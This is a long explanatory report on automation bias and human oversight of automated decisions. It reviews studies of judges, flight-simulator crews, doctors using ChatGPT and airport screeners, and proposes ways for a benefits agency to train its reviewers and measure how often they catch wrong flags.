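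Judges have years of practice weighing evidence about individuals, but research suggests that they override risk scores unevenly. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc describe work by Stevenson (2018) on Kentucky, which made risk scores mandatory in pretrial release decisions in 2011. Judges released more people at first, but the increase almost vanished within a few years. They were also more likely to accept a low score for a white defendant and to override a similar score for a black defendant. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a second Kentucky study, by Albright (2019), which linked a growing racial gap partly to such overrides and partly to judges in whiter counties following the scores more closely.

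Research in Maryland comes closer to testing whether judges catch errors. People there had made mistakes when calculating the recommended sentences given to judges. De-Arteaga and colleagues report that judges tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly harsh, but were more likely to follow mistakenly lenient ones for violent offences. A judge can therefore correct mistakes in one direction and still miss them in the other. More generally, according to research that De-Arteaga and colleagues review, people who receive a prediction may decide better than they would alone, but still do worse than the prediction by itself.

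Officials do not always override automated outputs unevenly. In Allegheny County, De-Arteaga and colleagues found no sign that call workers' willingness to follow the mandatory label worsened racial disparities or varied with the poverty of a family's neighbourhood.

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, most of them at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, ran an experiment to test whether professionals would correct a system that they knew could discriminate (*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). They recruited 1,411 people who worked in banking or human resources in Italy and Germany, 44 per cent of whom had more than five years' experience. Each participant made twelve choices between two applicants for a job or a loan. Some had no help, while others received recommendations from one of two kinds of AI model.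 The "generic" kind used applicants' gender and nationality and strongly favoured men, while the "fair" kind used neither. The researchers told participants which kind they had, and warned those with the generic kind that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

Participants were equally likely to follow the fair and generic models, and their oversight did not prevent the generic models from producing discriminatory results. The fair models reduced bias by gender but not by nationality, because German participants still tended to prefer German applicants and Italian participants tended to prefer Italian applicants.

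The Commission has described these results in two ways. Its EU Policy Lab (2024) wrote in a summary that overseers "largely ignored AI advice". The Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) emphasised that they were just as likely to follow a fair system as an unfair one. Both descriptions can be true. Gaudeul and colleagues report in a conference summary that participants followed the advice in 55 per cent of cases, and someone who picks one of two applicants without looking at the advice will agree with it about half the time. Participants seem to have given the recommendations little weight, even when the warning gave them a reason to distrust one kind more than the other.

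Their motives may explain some of this. Bankers earned more if the applicant they chose had repaid more money in an earlier game, and personnel staff earned more if theirs had solved more sums correctly. Neither group earned anything extra for treating applicants fairly. In interviews and workshops, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. This doesn't show that public officials would do the same, but officials have pressures of their own, such as targets for clearing cases, which could leave even an experienced official with no reason to act on an output they know is wrong.

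### Finding out who was right

People improve with practice mainly when they learn how their decisions turned out. White and colleagues cite studies in which people got better at matching faces after being told whether their answers were right or after working in groups. The specialist examiners may have benefited from both, since they worked alongside one another and discussed their cases.

Ordinary reviewers have less to learn from. White and colleagues cite an estimate that one passport application in 400 is fraudulent. A reviewer who checks 60 applications a day would see a fraudulent one about once every seven working days. If she missed it, she would probably never find out, because the applicant would have no reason to report the mistake. Even after 26 years, she could have very little idea how good she was at detecting fraud.

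Appeals give the official at the benefits agency a one-sided view of her mistakes. People who receive a wrong penalty sometimes appeal, so she may hear about a few of the flags she should have cancelled, if somebody tells her the result. Nobody appeals against a cancelled flag, so appeals don't show her which flags she was wrong to cancel. She might become too ready to cancel if she remembers only the penalties that a hearing officer overturned, or take it as proof that she is usually right if she never hears about appeals.

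The EU Policy Lab recommends giving decision-makers data about their own performance and possible biases, along with guidance on when to override. Participants in the Joint Research Centre's experiment had asked for this guidance, but the experiment tested neither measure. The benefits agency could start by sending each appeal decision to the official who confirmed the flag. It would also have to recheck some cancelled flags, or she would learn only about the flags she was wrong to confirm.

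Experience would probably help most with a flag like the cleaner's, because an official who has seen hundreds of late wages will recognise the arrears on the payslip. It would help less with the school cook's duplicated pay, since twenty years of benefits law would not teach an official about payroll codes. If those years had made her suspicious of catering staff, she might believe the inflated figure more readily than a new recruit would.

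## Does training on automation bias work?

People trained on automation bias have followed fewer of a system's wrong outputs, but they still follow many of them. The training has done little to help them notice what a system misses. Most of the evidence comes from students, doctors and soldiers. Citron's proposal to train hearing officers about the bias drew on laboratory research, and the most relevant experiment put students in a flight simulator.

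### Three ways to train a crew

Skitka describes this experiment in the same NASA report as the one with 80 students, and both used the same simulated flying task. This one had 144 students in 96 crews, with 48 students flying alone and the rest in pairs. As before, the students knew that the automated aid could fail, and it failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions, for example by reporting that a gauge had entered its red zone when it hadn't.

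The crews received one of three kinds of training. Trainers told some crews that they could check the aid's instructions against the gauges and map, and told others that they must. The trainers told a third group to check every instruction, and also explained that people tend to rely too much on automated aids, what omission and commission errors are, and how to avoid them. The test began after five minutes of practice.

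| What the crews learned | Wrong instructions followed, out of six | Share followed |
|---|---|---|
| They could check | 3.84 | 64% |
| They must check | 3.31 | 55% |
| What automation bias is, and that they must check | 2.59 | 43% |

The crews who learned about automation bias followed about a third fewer wrong instructions than those with the ordinary training. They also did significantly better than the crews who were only told to check, so explaining the bias seems to have helped. Telling crews to check made no significant difference on its own, but with roughly 32 crews in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a small benefit.

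No kind of training significantly changed the number of omission errors, however. Crews missed an average of 1.85 of the six events that the aid failed to announce. One likely reason training didn't help is that people are prompted to check a particular gauge when the aid gives an instruction, but get no prompt when it is silent. To catch an unannounced event, a student had to keep scanning every gauge while steering with a joystick. Similarly, a flag at the benefits agency shows the official which claim to open, but nothing prompts her to look for the second job that is missing from the tax file.

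Summaries of this research differ on which type of error the training reduced. In a 2000 journal article, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported fewer commission errors but no fewer omission errors. In the abstract of an earlier conference paper, the same team reported the reverse, that training reduced omission errors among students. The averages in the NASA report match the journal article, so the conference abstract probably contains a mistake or reflects an earlier analysis.

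Working in pairs did not help either. The second student in each pair was supposed to watch for problems while also doing 75 multiplication exercises, which stood in for a co-pilot's other duties. Skitka cites research on social loafing, the tendency to make less effort when other people share a task. A benefits agency that assigns each flag a second reviewer who has other work to do may therefore gain less than it expects.

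Suppose the agency's officials now confirm 90 of the 100 wrong flags each month. If the training worked as well on them as it did on the students, they would confirm about 61. That would spare about 29 people a month a penalty they did not owe, which is a good result for a short lesson, but about 61 would still be wrongly penalized.

There are two reasons to be careful with that estimate. The students took the test within minutes of their training, so nobody knows what they would have remembered a month later. The report also omits how often the trained crews ignored correct instructions. A crew that became suspicious of every instruction from the aid would also have followed fewer wrong ones.

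### "Cannot be prevented"

In their 2010 review of the experiments, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. The evidence supports them if "prevent" means "eliminate", since even the best-trained crews in the flight simulator followed more than a third of the wrong instructions. A parallel study found that the bias also persisted in crews of professional pilots.

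But an agency would be mistaken to treat their conclusion as a reason to skip training. A lesson that cuts commission errors by a third is worth having. The word "cannot" is also too strong for a handful of experiments in which people received brief instructions and went straight into a simulation. These experiments show that a short talk does not eliminate automation bias, but they provide little evidence about what repeated practice over several months could do.

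Parasuraman and Manzey give a good reason to expect training to have limits, because they explain over-reliance largely in terms of attention. People with several things to do turn their attention away from whatever the automation seems to be handling, and knowing about this tendency does not give them more attention. An official can believe that one flag in ten is wrong and still not open the payslip to check when 60 flags are left at four o'clock. If Parasuraman and Manzey are right, training should do more when it changes what people look at, rather than only what they believe.

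### Warnings and orders to check

The cheapest kind of training is a warning that the system can fail, which is meant to lower people's trust in it. All the crews in the flight simulator were warned in this way, and those given only the ordinary training followed 64 per cent of the wrong instructions. The bankers and personnel staff in the Joint Research Centre's experiment were warned about discrimination by the system and were just as likely to follow it.

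Feeling less responsible may be a bigger problem than trusting the aid too much. In the experiment with 80 students, Skitka asked the 40 or so who had used the aid what they thought of it. Those who said it let them "off-load responsibility" tended to follow more of its wrong instructions. The correlation was 0.66 (1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship), which is strong for a questionnaire. Students who thought the aid gave more bad instructions tended to follow fewer of them, with a weaker correlation of −0.44. That second result is hard to interpret, because students who caught the aid's mistakes would have counted more of them.

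This suggests that training should tell officials that they remain responsible for the decision, as well as warn them that the system makes mistakes. But the evidence is correlations among 39 students, which cannot show that changing their sense of responsibility would have changed their behaviour.

Ordering people to check every output is meant to make checking a duty. Skitka trained some crews to do this, and for half of all the crews also displayed the word "Verify" beside each of the aid's instructions. The prompt had no effect. It appeared beside both right and wrong instructions, so it gave crews no reason to check one more carefully than another. If the benefits agency put "Please verify" at the top of every flag, officials would soon stop noticing it.

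A warning that changes from case to case may do better. In a recent randomised trial, 72 doctors with AI training worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. The researchers had put serious errors in three of the recommendations. Half the doctors also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on a standard test, together with an accuracy rating and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on the ratings of three other language models. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than the other half.

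The doctors received the general accuracy figure and the traffic light together, so the overall result does not show which of them helped. Some doctors may also have started relying on the traffic light instead of checking for themselves, which would not help when the other models make the same mistake. This was a change to the screen rather than a form of training, but it fits what the agency already knows about its own system. A marker that appears only when an employer has reported two identical payments would show the official which flags need a closer look, and she could learn in training how to respond to it.

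### Practice on outputs that are wrong

People can also learn by seeing the system fail. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey tested this in 2008 with 24 people who ran a simulated industrial process. An automated aid diagnosed faults and recommended repairs, and the participants could check its diagnosis by calling up readings from the process. All knew the aid might be wrong, but some also saw it make wrong diagnoses during training.

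Participants who had seen the aid fail checked significantly more of the relevant readings afterwards, but still not all the ones they needed to. Those who followed a wrong diagnosis tended to have checked the least, which suggests that more checking would prevent some commission errors. But the experiment had only 24 participants, too few to estimate how many.

This kind of practice probably works because it makes failure easier to imagine and shows people what to look for. A new official who confirms the cleaner's penalty in a practice session and then sees the payslip knows to check payslips next time.

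Bahner and her colleagues also measured checking, which is more useful than distrust. An official who distrusts the system may cancel correct flags, but one who checks a correct flag will usually confirm it, though the extra checking takes time.

Showing officials the system's failures in training can mislead them if the proportion of failures is unrealistic. If half the practice flags are mistakes, officials may expect half of the real ones to be mistakes too. Practice therefore needs plenty of correct outputs, and the trainer has to say how often the real system is wrong.

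Training also needs feedback, which helped people in the face-matching experiments that White and colleagues cite. Face matching is a narrow visual skill, so the gain may not carry over to judging whether a claimant had a good reason for not declaring wages. But a practice session can at least show an official her mistakes both for and against claimants, which appeals cannot.

### Lessons in how AI works

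Many courses teach officials and professionals about artificial intelligence in general, on the theory that people who understand why a model makes mistakes will be better at spotting them. Two recent trials of doctors show how difficult it is to test this.

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Trust or Verify?*, set out the plan for a randomised trial of automation bias among doctors using ChatGPT. A preprint about the trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, says nobody knew whether doctors with AI training would still be vulnerable when they could choose whether to consult the model. According to a summary by NEJM Clinician, a medical publication, 44 doctors took part after completing a 20-hour course in AI literacy. Each received six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT's suggestions, which were error-free for one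 group and contained serious errors inserted by the researchers for the other.

About 70 per cent of the doctors in both groups consulted the suggestions, and those given flawed ones scored significantly lower for diagnostic reasoning. Twenty hours of lessons had evidently not fully protected the doctors from automation bias, even though they had trained for years to solve this kind of problem and could choose whether to use the model.

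The trial does not show whether the course helped, because every doctor had taken it and the comparison was between flawed and good advice. Without the course, doctors might have done even worse with the flawed advice, or just as well.

Part of the gap between the groups may also reflect the benefit of good advice. If a doctor would score 60 working alone, 70 with good advice and 55 with bad advice, comparing good with bad advice would show a difference of 15 points, even though the bad advice lowered her score by only five. A third group without any AI advice would have helped to separate the benefit of good advice from the harm of bad advice.

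The other trial, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, involved 60 licensed doctors. Its premise was that nobody knew whether AI training improved doctors' reasoning when they had access to a language model. But all its participants had received the training, so it too has no untrained group for comparison.

A large survey experiment gives reason to worry that very short courses could make automation bias worse. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, with advice from a human or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most likely to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew the most.

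This pattern resembles the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with a little skill overestimate how much they have. An hour's introduction to AI could conceivably replace an official's healthy suspicion with misplaced confidence. However, Horowitz and Kahn compared people who already differed in what they knew, rather than teaching them, and people who choose to learn about AI may already have been more enthusiastic about it. The participants were also members of the public with no responsibility for real aircraft.

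A general lesson on how language models invent facts would also not help an official at the benefits agency with either of its difficult cases. A coded rule flagged the cleaner, and the school cook was flagged because the tax file counted a payment twice. An hour on those two faults would probably help her more than 20 hours on artificial intelligence.

### Two ways to train missile crews

The American army and navy have trained people very differently to use similar automation. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compares the army's Patriot missile system with the navy's AEGIS. Both use radar to find and track threats in the air and can guide missiles to destroy them. Each can be set to fire without a human order, while a person watches and can stop it, or to leave more of the work to the crew.

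The army's 2002 guidance made automatic engagement the default for Patriot, largely because crews have very little time to react to a ballistic missile. Critics complained that the army's training consisted of rote drills and gave crews little practice in judgement. Patriot's good performance in the 1991 Gulf War gave crews another reason to trust it.

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the Patriot missile system twice misclassified coalition aircraft as threats, and three people died. Kahn and colleagues report that in some of that year's friendly-fire incidents the system was in semi-automatic mode, so it fired only after a person confirmed the engagement. The crew had the same formal power as an official who must approve each penalty notice, but their training and the army's guidance had prepared them to confirm engagements quickly and without much doubt.

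The navy tended to rely on the crew more than on automation. Several qualified sailors help identify each radar contact on an AEGIS ship, and they can do this by hand even when the system is working automatically. A 1991 navy training manual warned that the equipment for recognising friendly aircraft might be faulty, and told crews to have other aircraft investigate any contact that did not reply properly. But if time was short, it told them to assume the contact was an enemy.

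In 1988 the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing nearly 300 people. The ship's AEGIS system had correctly identified a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew reported a descending military one. They were fighting Iranian ships at the time and had received warnings of an attack that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship the year before.

The Patriot crews accepted a wrong output, while the Vincennes crew made the opposite mistake and failed to act on a right one. An agency that trains its officials only to doubt the system could end up with more mistakes like the Vincennes crew's. At the benefits agency these would be much less serious, since a cancelled flag usually means that somebody keeps a few hundred pounds, but they would still matter because the agency's job is to enforce the rules.

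It is harder to say how much training contributed to either disaster. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in 2005 and found fault with its operating philosophy, protocols, displays and software. Stress may explain what happened on the Vincennes better than the crew's training does. The services also had different missions, and the disasters were 15 years apart. Kahn and colleagues point out that both systems have been successful for decades, so a few incidents cannot show which service trained people better.

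A manager might tell officials to confirm any flag they have no time to check, which is much like the instruction to assume an enemy when time is short. That would undo most of what the officials learned in training. The agency would also have much less excuse than the navy, because a penalty notice can wait a few days.

### When the system changes

Even good training can go out of date. Kahn and colleagues describe how Boeing added software called MCAS to its 737 Max to help keep the aircraft stable, but did not explain the change well to pilots. Two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. American investigators found that the pilots on those flights, and on a third that narrowly avoided crashing, had not responded as Boeing assumed they would. The pilots had plenty of training, but the aircraft no longer behaved quite as their training had led them to expect.

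Training people takes more than sending them a note about a change. In 2023 Tesla issued a software update to stop drivers misusing its steering assistance, with a written summary that drivers could read or ignore. Benefits officials receive many emails, and they could likewise read or ignore a message about new payroll codes.

People may also carry their trust from one system to the next. Kahn and colleagues cite a study in which drivers who first used a more capable automated system then placed the same trust in others that might be less capable. If the benefits agency replaces its coded rule with a learned model, officials who found the rule reliable may expect the model to be just as reliable. The change is therefore a good time to give officials new practice cases, preferably before the model flags its first real case.

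Skills fade without use, too. In 2009 the autopilot on Air France Flight 447 switched off after ice caused inconsistent speed readings. The crew then stalled the aircraft, which crashed into the Atlantic. Confusing alarms were partly to blame, but the crash also raised concerns that automation had left pilots with too little practice at flying in difficult conditions. An official who only confirms flags could similarly lose the ability to work out a claimant's earnings from payslips and letters, unless she sometimes has to do it without seeing the system's figure.

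### A morning for the penalty reviewers

The benefits agency could combine the best-supported parts into a session of about three hours. Training ten reviewers this way would take 30 hours of staff time, compared with 200 hours for a 20-hour course like the doctors'.

The reviewers would first decide five closed cases as they usually do, before anyone mentions automation bias. Some would probably confirm a wrong flag. The trainer would then spend 15 minutes explaining commission and omission errors, using the mistakes the group had just made, and make clear that the person who confirms a flag is responsible for checking it. The flight simulator research supports giving this explanation, but the researchers did not test whether it works better after people have made a mistake of their own.

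The next half hour would cover what the tax file records, when it counts a payment twice, and which groups of claimants the system wrongly flags most often. The trainer would leave out neural networks and the history of AI. None of the trials compared lessons about a specific system with general ones, so this choice rests on reasoning about what the reviewers need to know.

Reviewers would spend most of the morning practicing. Each would work through 20 more closed cases, six of them wrong, and would have to name the document she used to test each flag. The table shows the kinds of cases the agency might include.

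| Practice flag | Right decision | What the reviewer should find |
|---|---|---|
| Wages that arrived a month late | Cancel | The line for arrears on the payslip |
| Pay that the tax file counted twice | Cancel | Two identical payments under different codes |
| A refund of travel costs | Cancel | The employer's description of the payment |
| A shift that an adviser said not to declare | Cancel | The record of the phone call |
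| An undeclared second job | Confirm | Payslips that match the tax file, and no good reason in the claimant's letters |
| Hidden wages in a job with irregular hours | Confirm | Shifts, pay and dates that all agree with the tax file |

The last case is meant to keep reviewers from treating irregular hours as an excuse. The trainer would also remind them that only one in ten real flags is wrong, compared with three in ten practice flags.

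After each case, the reviewer would learn whether she was right and see the document she should have opened. Suppose one reviewer cancels five of the six wrong flags and one of the 14 right ones, while another cancels all six wrong flags and seven of the right ones. The second catches one more mistake, but at the same rate, in a month with 1,000 flags of which 900 are right, she would cancel 450 correct penalties, compared with about 64 for the first. Reviewers need feedback on the correct penalties they cancel as much as on the wrong flags they miss.

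The session could include a few claims that the system never flagged, such as the one with a letter from a second employer, but the flight simulator study gives little reason to expect this to help much. The agency would do better to give someone the separate job of searching a sample of unflagged claims, because that person would at least know to look for problems.

For the final five cases, the reviewers would have too little time to check every flag. They would practise leaving a flag undecided when they could not check it, and their manager would have to promise that they could do the same in their real work. The evidence from missile crews makes this worth trying, but it is weak evidence of how people would behave in a benefits office.

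No trial shows how often reviewers would need to repeat the session. A reasonable guess is a shorter version with new cases every few months, and another whenever the rule or the data changes. The whole programme is also partly a guess, because the experiments behind it tested its parts separately and on people who were not public officials. To test it, the agency could first train five of its ten reviewers, chosen by lot, and compare both groups' decisions on seeded cases a month later, before training the rest.

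## How can an agency tell whether its overseers are competent?

The benefits agency could record that all ten reviewers attended the morning session, but that wouldn't show which of them would now open the cleaner's payslip. Bauer, who runs a compliance advisory firm, makes a similar complaint about oversight under the EU's AI Act. An outsider can check that a firm assigned and trained somebody, but Bauer calls this a "poor proxy" for whether that person can really override the system.

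Counting overrides would not help much either, since a careful reviewer and a careless one can have the same count.

### The same override rate, different mistakes

Suppose three reviewers each check the same 1,000 flags, of which 100 are wrong. Reviewer A cancels 60 wrong flags and 40 right ones. Reviewer B cancels 100 flags at random, so about 10 are wrong and 90 are right. Reviewer C confirms all 1,000.

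| Reviewer | Flags overridden | Wrong flags confirmed | Right flags cancelled | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| B | 10% | about 90 | about 90 | about 180 |
| C | 0% | 100 | 0 | 100 |

A manager who looked only at override rates would think A and B equally good. He might prefer B to C because B seems to use her own judgement, even though B makes nearly twice as many mistakes as C.

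The agency needs two rates to tell them apart. The catch rate is the share of wrong outputs that a reviewer cancels, and the false-rejection rate is the share of right outputs that she cancels. Reviewer A cancels 60 per cent of the wrong flags and 4.4 per cent of the right ones (40 out of 900). Reviewer B cancels 10 per cent of each, so she is no more likely to cancel a wrong flag than a right one.

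Adding up the mistakes treats a wrong penalty and a missed one as equally bad, which an agency may well dispute. If a wrong penalty is ten times as bad as a missed one, B does slightly better than C, but an official who cancelled all 1,000 flags would do better than either. The agency should decide how to weigh the two mistakes before it scores anybody. *Government by Algorithm* (2020), a report to ACUS, a US federal body that studies administrative procedure, advises agencies to choose their measures of success before they deploy a system, and to base them on the agency's mission, not just on efficiency.

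### Skill and caution

Signal detection theory is a way of measuring how well someone picks out a signal from noise. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people who check AI outputs for inaccuracy and unfairness. At the benefits agency, a wrong flag is the signal and correct flags are the noise.

The theory separates two things that an override count mixes together. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) defines sensitivity, written d′, as a person's ability to distinguish signal from noise. The response criterion is how much evidence she wants before she acts. In the simplest version of the theory, the evidence in right and wrong flags forms two overlapping bell curves, and d′ is the distance between their centres in standard deviations:

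d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false-rejection rate)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on a standard bell curve. For A, d′ is 0.25 − (−1.70), or about 1.95. For B, it is zero. It cannot be calculated for C because C never cancels anything.

*The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) sets out how the best threshold for cancelling a flag depends on how common wrong flags are and how bad each kind of mistake is. If one flag in ten is wrong, and cancelling a right flag is as bad as keeping a wrong one, a reviewer should cancel only when the evidence is at least nine times as likely to appear with a wrong flag as with a right one. If one flag in 100 is wrong, the threshold rises to 99 times.

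This helps to explain why people miss rare errors more often. Suppose a reviewer has A's sensitivity and uses the best criterion for when both kinds of mistake are equally bad. She would catch about 44 per cent of wrong flags when one in ten is wrong, but fewer than 9 per cent when one in 100 is, even though her skill is the same. If a wrong penalty were nine times as bad as a missed one, she should catch about 84 per cent of the wrong flags at the first office, even though she would also cancel about 150 of the 900 right ones. A low catch rate may therefore mean that the agency has made its reviewers too cautious about cancelling, which more training in reading payslips would not fix.

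Low sensitivity isn't always the reviewer's fault either. If the phone log is in a program that reviewers cannot open, all of them will miss the school cook's call.

Papers may define "hit" and "false alarm" in opposite ways, so readers comparing published figures have to check the definitions. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) defines a "hit" as accepting correct advice and a "false alarm" as accepting wrong advice, so A would have a hit rate of about 96 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 40 per cent. It also points out that a general readiness to accept advice improves results when the AI is more accurate than the person. High overall accuracy can therefore come from deferring to a good system, as with C, who is right 90 per cent of the time without opening a file.

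### Test images at the airport

All these rates depend on knowing which flags were wrong. One way to know is to mix real cases with seeded ones, whose right answers the agency already knows. Schwaninger and Wales, in *One year later*, trace the principle to a time before airport security screening, but airports have used it most systematically.

In threat image projection, software adds an X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag. If the screener suspects a prohibited item, she presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether she has found a test image. If she has, she examines the bag again without the image, in case it also contains a real threat. If she doesn't respond to a test image in time, the system displays a message that she missed it.

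In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025), Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues studied about 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The software added test images to 2.9 per cent of bags, and the screeners knew it was monitoring them. The researchers wanted to know how many tests it takes to score a screener reliably. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between screeners rather than chance.

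About 100 test images gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for comparing groups. If a score has consequences for an individual, such as compulsory retraining, the paper recommends a reliability of at least 0.8, which took 214 test images on average. A reliability of 0.9 took 481, but the average screener saw only 345 in half a year.

The scores became less reliable over the four years as screeners found more of the images. When nearly everyone scores above 90 per cent, the scores hardly distinguish the best screeners from the rest. The screeners may have become more skilled or learned to recognise the images, but the data cannot show which. Buser and colleagues advise airports to replace the easiest images when the average score approaches 90 per cent.

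The airport also ran covert tests, in which people tried to take real prohibited items through security. In 1,184 tests of baggage X-rays, screeners found 79 per cent of the items. Screeners who scored higher on test images were more likely to find the real items, with the odds rising by almost half for each standard deviation in their score. This is good evidence that seeded cases measure a real skill. But screeners found a larger share of the test images than of the real items, so a score of 90 per cent on test images does not mean that a screener would find 90 per cent of real items.

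The data also included no false-alarm rate, which matters because a screener can raise her catch rate by pressing the button more often. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005) report in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance* that, among 333 screeners of cabin bags, the rate of alarms when there was no test image ranged from 0 to 19 per cent. Some of those alarms may have been for real prohibited items, which the system did not record separately.

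Screeners of checked luggage usually don't see the passengers, so the software can show them whole fictional bags, half of them harmless, and measure both how often they detect threats and how often they raise false alarms. The scores of 74 such screeners were also much more consistent than those of the cabin screeners. After one month, the correlation between results on odd and even days was 0.70, compared with 0.19 for the cabin screeners, partly because the images were harder and varied less by chance.

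### Seeding penalty flags

The benefits agency could build seeded flags from closed cases, changing names and other identifying details. It would need to include correct flags as well as wrong ones, or reviewers could score well by cancelling every flag. The software would have to stop seeded cases from triggering penalty notices and keep them out of the agency's statistics and its model's training data. Reviewers should know that seeded cases exist but not which ones they are.

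Even 50 seeded errors say little about one person. If a reviewer catches 30 of them, her catch rate is 60 per cent, with a margin of about 14 percentage points either way:

1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 50) ≈ 0.14

If a reviewer catches 30 of 50 deliberately seeded errors, her true detection rate could easily be 46 or 74 per cent. A colleague who caught 35 might be no better. Halving this margin of about 14 points would take 200 seeded errors. The agency can estimate the whole office's detection rate much sooner, because ten reviewers with 50 different errors each provide 500 results, which gives a margin of about four points.

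Each of the ten reviewers handles about 100 real flags a month. Giving each of them 50 seeded errors would take 17 months at three a month, which is roughly the airport's rate. At ten a month it would take five months, but nearly one flag in five would then be wrong, and reviewers might become more alert than usual. Airports want this effect, since they use test images partly to keep screeners expecting threats, but an agency measuring how its staff normally perform has to allow for it.

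The main burden is time. If each of the office's ten reviewers got 50 wrong and 50 right flags and spent ten minutes on each flag, the reviews would take about 167 hours in total. Writing the flags would take more time, and real claimants would wait slightly longer for decisions.

Seeded flags also work only for errors that a reviewer can find in the file. She can't phone an invented school cook to ask what an adviser told him unless the agency employs somebody to answer. If the invented files look artificial, reviewers will learn to spot them. Buser and colleagues cite research in which screeners judged about a third of the test images at one airport to be unrealistic.

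Some airports reward or penalise screeners for their scores. A benefits agency should hesitate to do the same based on results from 50 cases, but it could reasonably offer low scorers more practice.

### A second opinion

In a blind second review, another official reviews a sample of real cases without knowing what the first official decided. The second official should not see the system's risk score either, since it could lead both officials to the same mistake. If they disagree, a third person or a panel decides who was right.

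The sample has to be random and include both confirmed and cancelled flags. Reviewer A confirmed 900 flags and cancelled 100, so the agency might check all 100 cancelled flags and a random 100 of the confirmed ones. Among the cancelled flags, it would expect to find 40 that she should have confirmed. Among the 100 confirmed flags, it might find four wrong penalties, which suggests about 36 in all 900. But because that estimate is based on only four cases, the true total could plausibly be from 10 to 90.

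At 15 minutes per case, checking the 200 flags would take 50 hours. Unlike seeded cases, these involve real people, so the agency has to correct any wrong penalty the second official finds. The best time for the review is therefore before the notice goes out. The agency also has to decide beforehand what to do when the second official would have confirmed a flag that the first official cancelled. Reopening the case may be unfair to a claimant who has been told it is over, and in some places the law may not allow it.

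Two officials can also agree on a wrong decision. If neither knows that the tax file sometimes counts a payment twice, both will penalise the cook, and the review will record their decision as correct. An analyst who knows the data's faults should therefore check some of the cases on which the officials agreed.

*Beyond AI advice* models an arrangement that takes less of a second person's time, in which an official and the AI decide separately and the second person decides only when they disagree. This may improve decisions, but it would be a poor test of overseers, because the second person never sees the cases in which the official and the AI made the same mistake. Those are the cases that automation bias produces.

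### Deciding some cases without the system

The law professors David Freeman Engstrom and Daniel Ho propose "prospective benchmarking," in which an agency that adopts an AI tool has officials decide a random set of cases without it, and compares those decisions with the ones officials make using the tool. Benchmarking would continue after the agency adopts the new procedure, unlike Coglianese's proposed trial, which would take place before the agency drops the old one.

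The benefits agency could hide the risk score from reviewers on 100 randomly chosen flags a month. A panel would then decide the right answer for a sample of flags reviewed with the score and a sample reviewed without it. If reviewers made 70 mistakes per 1,000 flags without the score and 80 with it, showing them the score would be causing more mistakes, however accurate the score was by itself. Douglas County's trial made a similar comparison by letting only some teams see the score.

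The agency could also compare its reviewers with the system alone. The European Union's data protection supervisor (EDPS, 2025) warns that adding a person to a decision process does not guarantee better outcomes. If reviewers leave as many mistakes as C, who confirms everything, the agency is getting very little protection for their salaries.

To measure omission errors, the agency would also have to give officials some randomly chosen claims that the system never flagged. Engstrom and Ho knew of no serious attempt to do this for a tool the US Securities and Exchange Commission used to select investment advisers for attention. But if hidden earnings are rare, officials might have to read several hundred files to find a handful of cases.

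Random assignment matters because volunteers differ from everyone else. The US Social Security Administration compared offices that chose to group similar disability cases with those that refused to. The volunteers got better results, but this could be because they had keener managers.

Officials give up any benefit of the tool in the cases they decide without it. Engstrom and Ho accept this loss because the agency does not yet know whether the tool helps. Their argument is weaker when a tool has already been shown to work, especially where a mistake could injure someone. Random assignment also means that similar claimants go through different procedures, which an agency should be ready to explain in public.

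Engstrom and Ho point out two other problems. Officials who have used a system for years may look only for what it flags, even when they cannot see its output, so the comparison would make the system look better than it is. Engstrom and Ho suggest including people who had long experience before the system arrived, though such people will become harder to find. Officials who fear for their jobs may also take unusual care over the benchmark cases. However, deciding some cases unaided would help officials keep the skills the agency needs to check the system.

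### Figures from real agencies

Very few agencies publish the catch rate and the false-rejection rate. *System Errors and Due Process* (2025), a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, argues that even large, well-funded agencies have no incentive to audit themselves. It notes that the Yale scholar Jerry Mashaw called for quality assurance in agencies decades ago, because fair hearings alone would not make decisions accurate.

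The airport's 79 per cent is the closest thing to a published catch rate, but it depends on how well the testers hid the items. The odds of finding an item in the most complex tests were about an eighth of those in the simplest. Each screener faced only two or three covert tests on average, so the figure measures the checkpoint's performance and is almost no use for judging individuals.

Allegheny County's call workers overrode about a third of the tool's "mandatory" labels. That rate alone would not show whether they were perceptive or stubborn. It was possible to tell only because the software fault made it possible to identify which labels were mistaken, and few agencies will have a similar chance to check.

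Michigan reversed 44 per cent of the fraud findings that investigators had handled, but that figure does not measure how often investigators caught errors. The review covered only people who had received a penalty, not those an investigator had cleared. Many of the reversals also came from the agency's rule on averaging wages, so they are poor evidence about any individual investigator's competence.

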